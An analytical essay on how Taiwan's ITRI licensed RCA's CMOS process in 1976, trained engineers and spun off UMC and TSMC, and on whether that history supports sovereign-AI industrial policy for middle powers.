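# Taiwan's ITRI, the 1976 RCA licence and TSMC as a template for AI industrial policy

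## How Taiwan acquired chipmaking, 1973 to 1994

Taiwan dominates the contract manufacture of computer chips. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) alone held 61 per cent of that market in the last quarter of 2023, according to Ling-Ming Huang's *A Short History of Semiconductor Technology in Taiwan*. Taiwan's chip industry grew largely out of one laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), which the state founded in 1973 to do applied research. In March 1976 ITRI bought a licence to an ageing chip process from the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). It sent engineers to learn the process in RCA's factories and built a plant in Taiwan. The chipmaker United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) came out of ITRI in 1980, and TSMC followed in 1987.

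People now cite this history in arguments about industrial policy, meaning government action to build up chosen industries. In a March 2026 essay for Asterisk, Karthik Tadepalli presents ITRI as a model for technology policy but does not discuss artificial intelligence. Others cite Taiwan's rise in support of national AI programmes.

The men who ran the project described it in the Computer History Museum's interview series *Taiwanese IT Pioneers* (2011). They spoke some 35 years after the event, and a few had become rivals, but they correct later retellings on several points.

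### Assembly work and a new laboratory

In the early 1970s, Taiwan's electronics industry was mostly assembly. Foreign companies shipped in components, and Taiwanese workers put the products together in duty-free zones. Many of these workers were young women from the countryside. Chiu writes in *Human Circuits in Cold War Taiwan* that the companies valued them for "speed, dexterity, and obedience". The work paid little and didn't teach chipmaking, but it did teach people how to run a factory. Hu Ding-hua, the engineer who directed the chip project, told the Computer History Museum that staff from the local plants of Texas Instruments, Philips and Philco-Ford had already worked under first-rate manufacturing systems and lacked only the semiconductor technology. He also recruited from what remained of local semiconductor companies that had not prospered.

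Sun Yun-suan, an engineer and the minister of economic affairs, wanted to move the country beyond cheap labour. He visited the Korea Institute of Science and Technology in 1969 and 1970. Taiwan Today reports that he concluded it succeeded because it stood outside the government and could pay two or three times a civil servant's salary. His proposal for a similar body in Taiwan caused an uproar in the legislature in 1972. In 1973 he merged three laboratories, for chemicals, metals and minerals, into ITRI. Chintay Shih, who later led one of the training teams, told the Computer History Museum that when the oil crisis followed, growth fell from above ten per cent to one or two, which convinced Sun that Taiwanese industry needed technology quickly.

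In 1974 seven men met in a Taipei breakfast shop and agreed that Taiwan should acquire the technology of integrated circuits, which put many transistors on one piece of silicon. They included Sun and Pan Wen-yuan, a Chinese-American engineer who directed research at RCA. The meeting is the best-known episode in this history, but Hu thought retellings exaggerate it. Several of the men had known one another for years, and in 1965 Pan had helped start a series of seminars at which specialists from IBM and Bell Labs taught Taiwanese engineers. The 1970 seminar had already covered integrated circuits.

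Pan wrote the proposal and gathered a Technical Advisory Committee of Chinese-American engineers, who helped choose the technology and vet recruits. Ding-Yuan Yang, who would lead the training in America, told the Computer History Museum that he flew to New York and spent several hours answering committee members' questions.

Pan's plan had opponents in Taiwan and among the Chinese-American engineers. According to Huang, they thought the government and its institutes should create good conditions for innovation but not make or sell chips. ITRI did the opposite and exceeded its mandate. Hu says the original plan provided only for a small "shop" that would process 500 wafers a week (the silicon discs on which a factory makes many chips at once), enough to show that the technology worked. He built for 4,000 a week because he considered a technology industrial only if a plant could use it for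 mass production at a competitive cost.

### What RCA sold, and why

To make chips, a factory coats the wafer, projects a pattern onto it through a plate called a photomask, etches or treats the exposed areas, and repeats the cycle many times. The full recipe is called a process. Engineers in this period named each process generation by the smallest feature it could make, measured in microns (thousandths of a millimetre). More advanced processes make smaller features. If every dimension of a circuit shrinks in the ratio of 7.5 microns to 3, the circuit takes up (3/7.5)², or about a sixth, of its original area.

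RCA's process was about 7 to 7.5 microns. Hu gave the higher figure, and Wang (2003), in *Technology Transfer in Taiwan's Semiconductor Industry, 1974-1983*, gives 7.0. RCA was well behind the leading edge of the time, which Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk puts at 3 microns. It was also well behind Yang's previous employer, Harris Semiconductor, which he remembered was already working at 5 microns, a size he called quite advanced.

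The process was CMOS, which builds circuits from complementary pairs of transistors. The pairs take up more room than single transistors but use very little power, which suited battery-driven products such as electronic watches. Many engineers in the mid-1970s expected more from a rival type, NMOS, which was faster and which Intel was adopting for memory chips. Some advisers with an IBM background told ITRI it could not make CMOS work, since IBM had not.

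ITRI sent its request for proposals to about thirty American companies. Fairchild asked for $12 million in royalties, as much as the whole project budget Hu remembered (NT$489 million over four years). Shih put the budget at $10 million, the figure most retellings use. RCA opened at $7.5 million and came down to about $3 million in negotiations. Pan had resigned from RCA before they began, to avoid a conflict of interest. So the $10 million was the cost of the whole project, including plant and equipment, and roughly a quarter to a third of it went to RCA. ITRI and RCA signed on 5 March 1976.

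For that money, RCA taught ITRI the manufacturing process and handed over, very cheaply, a library of hundreds of circuit designs that ITRI could revise for its own products. RCA was also the only one of the seven remaining candidates that would train ten chip designers. Hu thought that without those ten, Taiwan's chip design industry would have started years later. Shih recalled that other companies gave little thought to training and expected buyers to follow instructions and call for help when something broke.

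RCA had its own reasons to sell. Yang said semiconductor firms on the American East Coast were short of money in 1974 and 1975. Shih described RCA as a long-established company, past its best years, that had done well in CMOS when few people thought it important.

ITRI took an old process both because it suited a product and because RCA was willing to license it. Tadepalli thinks the choice was deliberate, since ITRI knew it could make 7.5-micron watch chips, whereas 3-micron chips demanded equipment and cleanliness that Taiwan could not guarantee. The interviews only partly support this. Pan's committee did have watches in mind, but Shih recalled that ITRI kept pressing RCA to include NMOS in the deal, and that RCA dropped its own NMOS work halfway through the contract and offered a different technology instead. Yang added that many American companies did not want to transfer technology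 at all, or named an impossible price.

### The training in America

Sources differ on the number of trainees. By Yang's account, about 36 people went in all, but only 19 or 20 stayed for long, the designers for twelve months and the process engineers for nine. The rest made shorter visits, some of only a week or two. The often-cited figure of 19 refers to the first group, which left in April 1976, according to Taiwan Today. Shih's "about forty" rounds up the total.

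They divided by place and subject:

- In New Jersey, Yang's group learned circuit design and coordinated the whole transfer with a small RCA project office.
- In Findlay, Ohio, Shih's group learned the manufacturing process, including how engineers trace and remove the causes of defects.
- In Florida, at RCA's other manufacturing site, a group under Eugene Hsu studied the process and its equipment.
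- In California, by Shih's account, C. C. Chang and two colleagues worked on testing, though Yang remembered Chang as being with him in New Jersey.

Robert Tsao, who later headed UMC, told the Computer History Museum that he spent two months on production planning and brought RCA's planning rules home.

Much of what the trainees came for was tacit knowledge, which people gain by practice and documents cannot fully convey. RCA paired each trainee with an experienced "big brother" on the production line, then left the trainees to run night shifts by themselves. This took about a month of talks with the labour unions, because only union members had the right to touch the equipment. Yang told his engineers to write down everything they saw, down to the cleaning tissue, because RCA's own staff did not always know which details mattered.

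He also insisted on taking a Taiwanese product through every step. The product, a controller for high-altitude balloons intended for psychological warfare against mainland China, did not perform well. The exercise also revealed that the contract did not require RCA to teach ITRI how to make photomasks. ITRI bought that technology from another American company, IMR, and sent two people to Hewlett-Packard to learn quality control, where RCA was weak.

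Taiwan's bureaucracy was another obstacle. RCA would guarantee results only if ITRI installed the same equipment RCA used, but Taiwanese law required open bidding for large purchases. Tsao spent weeks pleading with the audit office, then placed the orders through a government purchasing agency in New York, a loophole he called illegal. Investigators pursued him for almost a year.

### The demonstration plant

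ITRI's plant began production at the end of 1977 and did better than people expected. Yield, the share of manufactured chips that work, is the most important measure in chipmaking. Within six months the plant's yield reached 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in RCA's own factories, according to Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk. Huang puts it above 70 per cent, also ahead of RCA, and Hu spoke of 80 per cent.

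A higher yield lowers the cost of each good chip, because a factory spends as much on a bad chip as on a good one. Suppose a batch of 100 chips costs RCA and ITRI the same. RCA divides that cost among 50 good chips and ITRI among 70, so each good chip costs ITRI 50/70 as much, or about 29 per cent less, before counting any saving on wages.

Why ITRI did better is undocumented. The participants have explanations, and they differ:

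| Interviewee | Reasons given for the high yield |
|---|---|
| Hu | Disciplined staff who followed standard procedures, so that errors recurred in the same form and engineers could correct them |
| Shih | Well-educated engineers, determination, and more careful machine operators than in America |
| Yang | Graduates in place of ordinary American line workers, with better equipment and a cleaner plant |
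| Tsao | New equipment and a low initial target |

None of them provides production data that would separate the causes. Hu also pointed out that yield depends on chip design, so the comparison with RCA is fair only if both plants were making similar products.

Selling the chips was harder at first. No Taiwanese company trusted a component from a research institute, and the first order came from a Hong Kong watchmaker who had been at university with Shih. Hu had assumed that he could ask for more public money once the plant was running, but the state budget required applications 18 months in advance. The staff took a temporary pay cut of 20 per cent. By 1978 the plant was making more than a million chips a year, mainly for watches. Hu calculated from its accounts that a commercial version could earn a profit of over 21 per cent, and took that estimate to the ministry.

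### UMC and the gap that remained

The result was UMC, ITRI's first spin-off, formed from the institute's staff and technology. Shih recalled that no private company would take a stake of more than about 15 per cent and that some withdrew halfway. He said the government made up the shortfall by pressing businesses to invest and by using money from state-linked investment bodies.

The people involved remember ITRI keeping its demonstration plant when it spun off UMC, although Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk says ITRI gave the plant to UMC as a gift. Hu had planned to turn the plant into a company and had placed it on the edge of the ITRI site for that purpose, but the land and machines were state property and the law did not allow him to transfer them. Shih also gave a technical reason, that the plant used three-inch wafers just as the industry was moving to four-inch ones. So UMC built a new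 factory, and ITRI kept running the old plant in competition with it, which Tsao still resented in 2011.

UMC was the first company to build in the Hsinchu Science Park, which the government opened beside ITRI and two technical universities around 1980. The park offered cheap loans, tax relief and duty-free inputs. It also offered good housing and a bilingual school to attract Taiwanese engineers back from America. The National Academies' *Taiwan’s Industrial Technology Research Institute* recounts that K. T. Li, the senior official behind the park, had consulted Frederick Terman, the Stanford dean who helped to create Silicon Valley.

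UMC started production in April 1982 and expected to lose money. A change in American rules rescued it by letting consumers buy their own telephones instead of taking them from the phone company. Taiwan's telephone exports rose from 4 million to 24 million in 1983, and UMC made the dialling chip. The boom collapsed that autumn, leaving the factory with almost nothing to make for nearly half a year.

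Taiwan's technology had not caught up either. ITRI had needed three years to absorb RCA's process and another three to pass it on to UMC. By then, as Wang points out, the leading American and Japanese firms had reached 1.5 microns. Hu recalled UMC's process as "better than 3.5" microns, while Tsao recalled it as 5. By either account, UMC could not compete directly with the leaders. Yang concluded that a transferred technology becomes obsolete unless somebody keeps paying to renew it, and he said that the government went on to invest billions after the RCA licence.

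### TSMC and the foundry

The next investment was a programme in very large scale integration (VLSI), the denser chips that the leading firms were by then making. ITRI built a second plant for it, with six-inch wafers. Meanwhile, returning engineers had set up small companies in Hsinchu that designed chips but could not afford factories. By 1985 three of them, Quasel, Mosel and Vitelic, were asking the government to help pay for plants, UMC wanted to expand, and the National Science Council was proposing a shared facility. The chip industry was in a severe slump that year, and the ministry was willing to back only one factory.

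Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, arrived as president of ITRI that August, and Li asked him to solve the problem. On 10 September Chang presented the cabinet with two options. It could create a new company, which he had already named TSMC, to manufacture for all the designers, or expand UMC for the same purpose. The ministers agreed only that there would be one company. Li preferred the new one, because UMC sold chips of its own.

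A foundry makes chips that other companies design. A pure-play foundry sells no chips of its own, so its customers need not fear that it will compete with them. The model also makes a plant easier to keep full, because orders come from many customers. UMC's factory had nearly emptied when it depended on its own telephone chips. Tsao compared a chip plant to a hotel that covers its costs at about 60 per cent occupancy. Below that level the losses are heavy, and above it most of each extra dollar is profit.

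Credit for the foundry idea is disputed. Tsao says that he proposed a foundry in 1984, that Chang advised against it, and that TSMC then followed his plan. Hu, who had seen the papers, thought that neither man invented the idea. In 1978 ITRI's newsletter had described Taiwanese firms designing chips for ITRI to make, and by 1979 the Caltech professor Carver Mead was comparing such a factory to a printing press that serves many authors. In Hu's reading, Tsao's version was closer to a service for member companies, while Chang's was open to anyone.

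Chang wanted a well-known foreign partner to reassure local investors. He approached more than a dozen chip companies, and only Philips, the Dutch electronics group, responded positively. Philips first asked for half of the new company in exchange for its technology. ITRI's negotiators showed that ITRI had already mastered part of that technology through the VLSI programme, and Philips settled for 27.5 per cent, which it paid for in cash, according to Huang. The Taiwanese state and local investors held the rest. Tadepalli writes that Philips also transferred its VLSI technology. Both accounts can be correct if the transfer was made under separate terms.

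TSMC opened in 1987 and, unlike UMC, got the use of ITRI's second plant. According to Tsao, whose company competed with TSMC, ITRI had spent five years and $100 million on the plant, TSMC rented it for $2 million and took over 500 to 600 trained staff, and ITRI paid TSMC $7 million for research. Shih, who was on the other side, agrees that the two companies began very differently. ITRI had imported and mastered a technology before passing it on to UMC. For TSMC, it looked for a partner, raised the capital and transferred the technology all at once, while the research was still going on, because Chang thought the laboratory's pace too slow for world competition.

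### The submicron dispute

In 1990 ITRI launched a "submicron" programme to develop chips with 0.35-micron features, which brought it into conflict with the industry it had started. Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk reports the established companies' objections. UMC's chairman argued that ITRI's spin-offs enjoyed public subsidies and that further work on advanced chips would tilt the market towards them. The companies also said that their own research had overtaken ITRI's, so the country no longer needed a state laboratory for this work. UMC was itself a spin-off, as Tadepalli notes, but its complaint was consistent, because it had objected to competition from ITRI's first plant since the early 1980s.

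In 1993 the Ministry of Economic Affairs cancelled the annual budget that ITRI's founding terms had guaranteed. The National Academies chapter instead reports that the legislature halved ITRI's budget in 1994, after critics complained that public money was going to companies that no longer needed help. These may be successive reductions in public funding or two accounts of the same event. ITRI still spun off another chipmaker, Vanguard International Semiconductor, in 1994. Yang said that by 2011 individual companies were spending more on research than ITRI's entire budget, and he thought that was how it should be.

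## The case for copying Taiwan, in chips and in AI

Tadepalli's essay in Asterisk draws three lessons from ITRI's history, and for each he gives a reason why it should hold outside Taiwan.

### Start near what the country can already do

In 1973 Taiwan had a low-skilled workforce, almost no scientific research and no technologically advanced companies, but it did have an electronics assembly industry. Tadepalli argues that ITRI succeeded because it brought that industry a technology it could master, chips for watches, instead of the more prestigious computer chips. A country can use foreign technology only if enough of its people understand it, an ability economists call absorptive capacity. Taiwan's assembly firms had some of this capacity, and each new product added more. He cites France's Plan Calcul for computers as an example of a state trying to skip the early steps.

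Sun Yun-suan also had ITRI report to the economics ministry rather than the science council, so its managers had to show economic results within a few years and couldn't simply follow their scientific interests.

All this depends on one step leading to the next. If Taiwan had licensed an old process and only run it, it would have fallen further behind as the process aged. So Tadepalli thinks the training in RCA's plants was the most important part of the deal. In an interview for Ideas in Development's *How two research institutes, founded in 1973, changed Taiwan and Brazil*, he said that without the trained engineers the licence would still have helped, but would not have led to Taiwan's present dominance.

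Lukasz Bednarski gives developing countries similar advice in Engelsberg Ideas' *Made in Taiwan*. He says they should ask foreign firms for older technologies that still sell, because no company will share its best, and insist on learning to design a plant as well as run one.

### Put the skill in private firms

ITRI planned for its staff to leave. A laboratory that trains good engineers and keeps them does little for industry, and may harm it by taking the best people.

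ITRI recruited engineers partly through conscription. University graduates owed military service but could work at ITRI for at least four years instead, which brought in about 400 top engineering graduates a year. ITRI also paid for employees to take doctorates and MBAs at Stanford and MIT, at an average cost of $400,000 each. It had started with ten PhDs. By the late 1990s, 900 of its 6,000 employees had PhDs, and ITRI had sponsored 120 of them.

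ITRI aimed for 15 per cent of its staff to leave each year, and about 85 per cent of those who left joined Taiwanese firms. With 6,000 employees, meeting that target would move about 765 people into local industry each year. By the late 1990s, about 40 per cent of the managers in the Hsinchu park's firms had worked at ITRI.

The reasoning is that tacit knowledge spreads when people change jobs. A private firm loses its investment in training an engineer if the engineer leaves for a competitor, so it has reason to train fewer people than the industry as a whole needs. ITRI did not have this problem because it wanted its engineers to move into industry.

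Policy was only one reason people left ITRI. According to Bednarski in Engelsberg Ideas, once UMC had shown that chips could make money, large Taiwanese companies entered the business and hired so many of ITRI's staff that its turnover reached 80 per cent. The figure is undated, but it suggests that a government copying the 15 per cent target would also need companies eager to hire the people who leave.

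### Offer help that pays only if firms use it

A firm can benefit from a subsidy or a tariff without changing what it does. Governments try to attach conditions, but a firm with political influence can lobby against them. A firm that receives the blueprint for a chip plant, however, earns nothing from it until it builds the plant and makes chips, so officials don't have to enforce that condition.

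Research support has a political weakness, however, because firms readily defend a budget that pays them cash but may see a laboratory as a waste of money or a competitor. Tadepalli gives ITRI's photomask service as an example of how the institute kept firms' support. Chipmakers need copies of their masks as spares and for different stages of production. Taiwanese firms didn't know how to make the copies, and sending the work abroad would have been too expensive. ITRI licensed the technology from IMR in 1979 and made copies for the whole industry, so every chipmaker could see what it would lose if the government closed the laboratory. In 1988 ITRI spun off the department as Taiwan Mask Corporation.

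ITRI also raised money for UMC and TSMC from established companies, which gave those companies a share in the newcomers' profits. Tadepalli thinks this worked because the electronics industry was in the unusual position of being big enough to protect ITRI politically but still wanting help, since its technology was basic and its profits were low.

This lesson has the weakest historical support of the three. Shih recalled that the government pressed reluctant businesses to invest in UMC, and Bednarski writes that officials "almost coerced" TSMC's local investors. Firms in the Hsinchu park also received cheap loans and tax relief. Because Taiwan provided subsidies and blueprints together, its record can't show what blueprints would have achieved alone.

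Tadepalli acknowledges the limits of his case. Few countries can staff a laboratory through conscription, and TSMC was a risky bet that could easily have failed. Other Asian economies also grew quickly in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of Taiwan's growth came from ITRI. In the Ideas in Development interview, he conceded that there is survivorship bias in studying ITRI because it succeeded while ignoring institutes that failed, but he argued that successes in technology policy are so rare that even biased lessons are worth having. That is a good reason to study ITRI, but it doesn't help a government estimate how likely a copy is to work.

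He would like to see one person trying to build the next ITRI for every ten trying to build the next DARPA, the American military's research agency.

### Sovereign AI

Tadepalli's Asterisk essay never mentions AI, and he doesn't apply ITRI's lessons to AI in the published account of the interview. He does write about AI elsewhere, including essays on self-improving AI and on Anthropic's computing power listed in his Roots of Progress profile, *Karthik Tadepalli*.

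Others have made the step from chips to AI, mostly in debates about sovereign AI, which means a country's ability to develop, run or control AI without depending on a foreign government or company. Advocates disagree about how much of that ability a country needs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) uses a looser definition, the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests, and considers full self-sufficiency impossible even for the United States and China. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a range from full domestic control to "managed interdependence" with foreign providers. A country can be at different points on that range for data, computing power, models and rules; for example, it might write its own rules and hold its own data but rent all its chips.

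The debate is mainly about middle powers, meaning economically advanced or large countries other than the United States and China. According to Lawfare, their governments and others have mainly pursued two strategies: developing AI models and acquiring computing infrastructure. People who draw lessons from the chip industry tend to make one of two arguments about what to do next.

### Learning by building

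One argument is that a country learns by building, so it should train models or make hardware even when buying them would be cheaper. Economists call this the infant-industry argument. If building at home costs $100 million a year more than buying, and after five years the local industry has learned enough to save $40 million a year, the country has spent an extra $500 million. It needs another twelve and a half years of savings to recover that, before interest. The skill therefore has to outlast the products on which people learned it. This happened in Taiwan, where RCA's process was soon obsolete but engineers who had trained on it went on to run the industry.

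*Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026) makes this argument for India. The government's IndiaAI Mission has a budget of about ₹104 billion, 44 per cent of it for computing power. It set out to assemble 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that train and run most AI models, and had around 38,000 by late 2025. Bhandari credits the mission for this but objects that "compute purchased is not the same as capability built". He points out that most of the government's recent papers on AI treat computing power as something to procure and never as something to make.

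Bhandari wants India to find a component, material or process it could supply that the leading AI countries will need. One candidate is advanced packaging, which stacks chips so that memory sits close to the processor. The interposers that connect the chips need only a 65-nanometre process, far behind the leading edge, and he thinks India could easily build the plants. This resembles ITRI's choice of watch chips, which used an old process and had a growing market, though Bhandari does not make the comparison.

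His precedent is ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto wafers. In the 1990s it was a distant third behind Nikon and Canon and depended on the German firm Zeiss for its lenses. The two companies designed them jointly, and in 1998 ASML formed a European consortium to research printing with extreme ultraviolet light. It later worked with Intel, which wanted more than one supplier. ASML is now the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet machines.

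ASML's history supports persistence and partnership but fits poorly with Tadepalli's advice to start small. ASML was already in the business and bet on a technology that nobody had shown to work, whereas ITRI was new to chips and adopted a process that the leaders had moved beyond.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, a blog post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, makes the case for national AI models. It opens with POSCO, a South Korean steelmaker, and does not mention Taiwan. In 1969 the World Bank argued that South Korea should favour machinery over steel because it saw no comparative advantage in steel. The country had no iron ore and little domestic demand, and the world's most efficient producer was next door in Japan. By 1981 the Bank was calling POSCO "the world's most efficient producer of steel". The post argues that countries partly create their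 comparative advantages by choosing what to invest in, so a middle power should not rule out building models just because it is behind today.

Under the proposal, state-backed laboratories in middle powers would try to improve on the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They would not need to match frontier models, the most capable at a given time. Domestic companies could then add their own data and build specialised systems on the national model instead of each training one from scratch. The laboratory would serve these companies much as ITRI's photomask department served Taiwan's chip industry.

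But the post's argument relies at least as much on insurance as on learning. It proposes a national model mainly as a fallback in case the United States restricts access to better ones. A fallback can be worth its cost even if the country never becomes good at building models, so POSCO's history supports only part of the proposal.

### Becoming indispensable

The other argument is that other countries should look for a part of the AI supply chain where they could become the main supplier. Taiwan has no leading AI model, but it gains income and influence because leading AI developers depend on chips that TSMC makes.

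Finshots' *What does India need to do to catch up* applies the idea to India, dividing AI into five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure such as data centres, models, and applications. Taiwan passed over the glamorous layers and chose chips, and by late 2024 TSMC had about 67 per cent of the world's foundry revenue. Finshots argues that India should find its own layer that the world cannot do without. It recommends domestic computing infrastructure, Indian datasets and fast adoption of AI, because India has already rolled out digital identity and payment systems to a huge population.

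These may be sensible policies, but they don't follow from the Taiwanese example. Foreign AI companies need TSMC's factories, while they would like Indian customers but can build their products without them. Domestic data centres would reduce India's dependence on other countries, but they wouldn't make those countries rely on India.

Chatham House treats specialisation as one of four strategies, alongside aligning with a superpower, sharing resources with other countries, and buying from several suppliers. It cites ASML and TSMC as precedents. It advises governments to look for niches that suit their existing industries, concentrate investment on one or two, and trade what they make for guaranteed access to advanced models. It also wants them to be able to block foreign takeovers, and cites the British AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014 for around $500 million. It admits that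 nobody knows which companies will be the TSMCs and ASMLs of the 2030s.

Taiwan's government didn't foresee how important TSMC would become. Its ministers wanted one factory to serve small local design companies, and Morris Chang could interest only one foreign partner. TSMC became indispensable through decades of further work and investment. Its history is better evidence for building a useful business near existing strengths than for a government's ability to pick the next chokepoint.

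The two arguments also differ on what slow learning implies. *The myth of AI sovereignty* (World Economic Forum, 2026), first published in Foreign Policy, says that by the time TSMC's new Arizona plants are all running, they will be a generation behind the company's plants in Taiwan. It concludes that countries can move factories but not "learning curves", and should specialise instead of trying to build everything. Shih has similarly described Taiwan's strength in chips as the cumulative result of six decades of learning, according to *Six decades in the making* (Yu, 2026).

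Someone who favours building can accept all of this and argue that a country should start soon, while someone who favours a niche can argue that latecomers should avoid fields where others have a long lead. ITRI was able to enter late because RCA no longer put much value on its process and would teach it for a few million dollars. The choice between these views therefore depends largely on whether AI offers latecomers a similar way in.

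Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) combines the two arguments. It proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea concentrate on AI for robots and industrial equipment, in settings such as hospitals and power grids where buyers care who controls the system. These countries already have the factories and the data. The paper's most promising example is Noetra, a Japanese initiative that is developing robotics models with investment from 44 companies and organisations and help from a national research institute.

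### Who cites which precedent

Two more works recommend Taiwan's chip policy to other countries, though neither proposes an AI equivalent of ITRI. *Engineering Economy* (2026) recommends ITRI to Türkiye as an institution that earned its authority through competence rather than political patronage. Ferenczy and Lin (2025), in *From Domination to Co-Creation*, call Taiwan's approach a blueprint for Europe, which they think relies too heavily on subsidies to chipmakers.

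| Source | What it argues for | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli in Asterisk | Applied research institutes in technology policy | ITRI and the RCA licence |
| Bednarski in Engelsberg Ideas | High-tech industry in developing countries | ITRI and the RCA training |
| *Engineering Economy* | Türkiye's industrial development | ITRI and the founding of TSMC |
| Ferenczy and Lin | European industrial resilience | Taiwan's chip policy since the 1970s |
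| Bhandari | AI hardware in India | ASML |
| *Against Comparative Advantage* | National AI models | POSCO |
| Chatham House | Specialisation as one AI strategy for middle powers | ASML and TSMC |
| Finshots | An AI strategy for India | Taiwan and TSMC |
| World Economic Forum | AI niches in place of self-sufficiency | ASML and TSMC |

Discussions of ITRI do not cover AI policy, and few if any advocates of sovereign AI have built their case on the institute or on the RCA licence. Those who invoke TSMC admire the position it reached but leave out the licence, the training and the public spending that came before it.

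### The argument in numbered steps

An argument that ran all the way from ITRI to AI would need these premises:

1. Taiwan's state programme was a main cause of its success in chips.
2. The programme worked by methods that other governments can use. They can license a technology within reach, train people on it, move those people into firms, and keep paying for upgrades.
3. AI today resembles chipmaking in 1976 in the respects that made those methods work. Someone who owns useful technology is willing to teach it, a version behind the frontier is worth having, and a newcomer has time to move up.
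4. People who build AI systems gain skills that buyers do not, and those skills eventually repay the extra cost of building.
5. A country that begins this way can come to supply something that AI developers elsewhere need and cannot easily replace.
6. Therefore a middle power should fund an institution like ITRI for AI.

The conclusion needs premises 1, 2 and 3 and at least one of premises 4 and 5. Tadepalli defends premise 2 and, with reservations, premise 1. Bhandari and *Against Comparative Advantage* give versions of premise 4, and Chatham House and Finshots give versions of premise 5. If premise 1 or 2 is false, learning by building may still be worthwhile and indispensable niches may still exist, but ITRI's history is no longer evidence for either. None of them defends premise 3, the only premise that connects the chip industry of 1976 with AI today.

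## Did the state programme cause the success, and has it worked elsewhere?

The evidence that ITRI caused Taiwan to develop a chip industry that could sell abroad is much stronger than the evidence that it caused TSMC's later dominance of advanced chip manufacturing.

### Rival explanations

Taiwan already had an electronics industry when the state programme began. The chip historian Chris Miller said in *India's Chip War* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024) that foreign executives could easily imagine making chips in Taiwan because they were already assembling them there. The existing industry helped largely through ITRI, which recruited from the assembly plants. Assembly alone rarely led to chipmaking. According to research cited in *Conspicuous Failures and Hidden Strengths of the ITRI Model* (Noble, 1999), most of Southeast Asia stayed far behind Japan and Korea in high technology because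 it had no agency able to promote more advanced industries.

Growth across East Asia could plausibly explain Taiwan's rising incomes, but it doesn't explain its chip industry well. Noble points out that Hong Kong grew as fast as Korea and never developed a high-tech sector. Hong Kong differed from Taiwan in many other ways, so the comparison shows only that regional growth wasn't enough to produce one.

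The effect of engineers returning from America is harder to separate from that of the programme. American universities and companies, not ITRI, had trained many of them. But the state built the Hsinchu park partly to bring them home, and the chip designers among them created the demand for a shared factory. Experience in America didn't guarantee success either. Returnees founded two of Taiwan's hard disk companies in the 1980s, Cogito and Microscience, and both had closed by early 1992.

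Morris Chang's career at Texas Instruments is the strongest rival explanation for TSMC's dominance, and a government that copied ITRI could not count on finding someone like him. But his arrival can't explain how the industry began, because UMC had already been making chips for three years. He also built TSMC with ITRI's plant and staff. Y. P. Chyn, for example, left ITRI for TSMC in 1987 and was TSMC's co-chief operating officer when ITRI honoured him in September 2026 (Chen 2026, *TSMC's co-COO left ITRI in 1987 for a startup foundry*).

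TSMC also needed customers. "Fabless" companies, which design chips and pay others to make them, now account for roughly 90 per cent of semiconductor firms and a third of the industry's revenue, according to *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). Taiwan didn't create most of that demand, although foundries allowed designers to do without a factory. Singapore's Chartered Semiconductor, founded in the same year as TSMC, could sell to the same customers, so the growth of fabless firms explains why a foundry could become huge but not why the largest was Taiwanese.

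Access to American technology limits what other countries can copy more than any of these. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were American allies in the Cold War, and American firms were willing to share technology with them, partly because of US antitrust policy. Japanese firms shared much less with Korean firms, which they expected to become rivals. China used many of the same policies for decades but repeatedly failed to attract the foreign partners it wanted. ITRI used its access well, but it got that access because of American policy and RCA's need for money.

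### Similar programmes in other countries

India's Bharat Electronics is the closest comparison, because it also received technology from RCA. Pranay Kotasthane, a former chip designer who co-wrote a history of the Indian industry, told Schneider and Ottinger that the state-owned company began making transistors in 1959, received technology from Philips in 1962, and made nearly 20 million transistors at its peak. By the 1980s it was moving into integrated circuits, but it fell behind for lack of investment and ended up producing only for the government. It is unclear whether RCA trained Bharat's engineers as thoroughly as ITRI's, so training may account for part of the difference in results.

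A second state company, Semiconductor Complex Limited, came closer to matching Taiwan technically. It started making 5-micron CMOS chips in 1984, two years after UMC began production, also at 5 microns by Robert Tsao's recollection. It recruited graduates and PhDs from India's best engineering colleges, received technology from American Microsystems, worked with Rockwell and Hitachi, and eventually reached 0.8 microns. But it made niche chips for the space and nuclear programmes and never became a large commercial producer. Policy was not its only problem, because a fire destroyed much of its plant in 1989.

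Kotasthane mostly blames conditions in India after the transfers. Before 1991 the government restricted foreign currency so tightly that both companies struggled to import the machines they needed for the next process generation. As state enterprises, they also had little reason to export, and small government orders could not pay for repeated investment in new plants. The cost of a chip plant roughly doubles every four years, a pattern known as Rock's law. Bown and Wang (2024) put it at around $20 billion today.

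The Indian government couldn't afford two chipmakers, so it eventually told Bharat Electronics to stop making chips. Taiwan's ministers were also willing to pay for only one new factory in 1985, but UMC had private shareholders and commercial customers by then, and it kept operating alongside TSMC.

Government orders can support this kind of learning if the government uses them to bargain. In South Korea, the communications ministry controlled purchases for the telephone network and used them to persuade foreign suppliers such as Ericsson to share their switching technology and train staff at ETRI, the state electronics laboratory. ETRI then designed a telephone exchange suited to developing countries with large rural populations. Goldberg and colleagues recount that private firms took part in the research and did the manufacturing from the start. This is good evidence that a laboratory outside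 Taiwan could absorb foreign technology and pass it on, although Korea, unlike Taiwan, had large conglomerates to receive it.

Singapore's experience suggests that a government can create a foundry like TSMC without matching its dominance. Chartered Semiconductor began there in 1987 in partnership with two American chip companies, Sierra and National Semiconductor. It became a real competitor in the foundry business but never approached TSMC's size. In the industry survey that Goldberg and colleagues use, Singapore supplied 8 per cent of the wafers that fabless firms bought between 2004 and 2019, and Taiwan supplied 56 per cent. An Abu Dhabi state investor bought Chartered in 2009 and merged it into GlobalFoundries.

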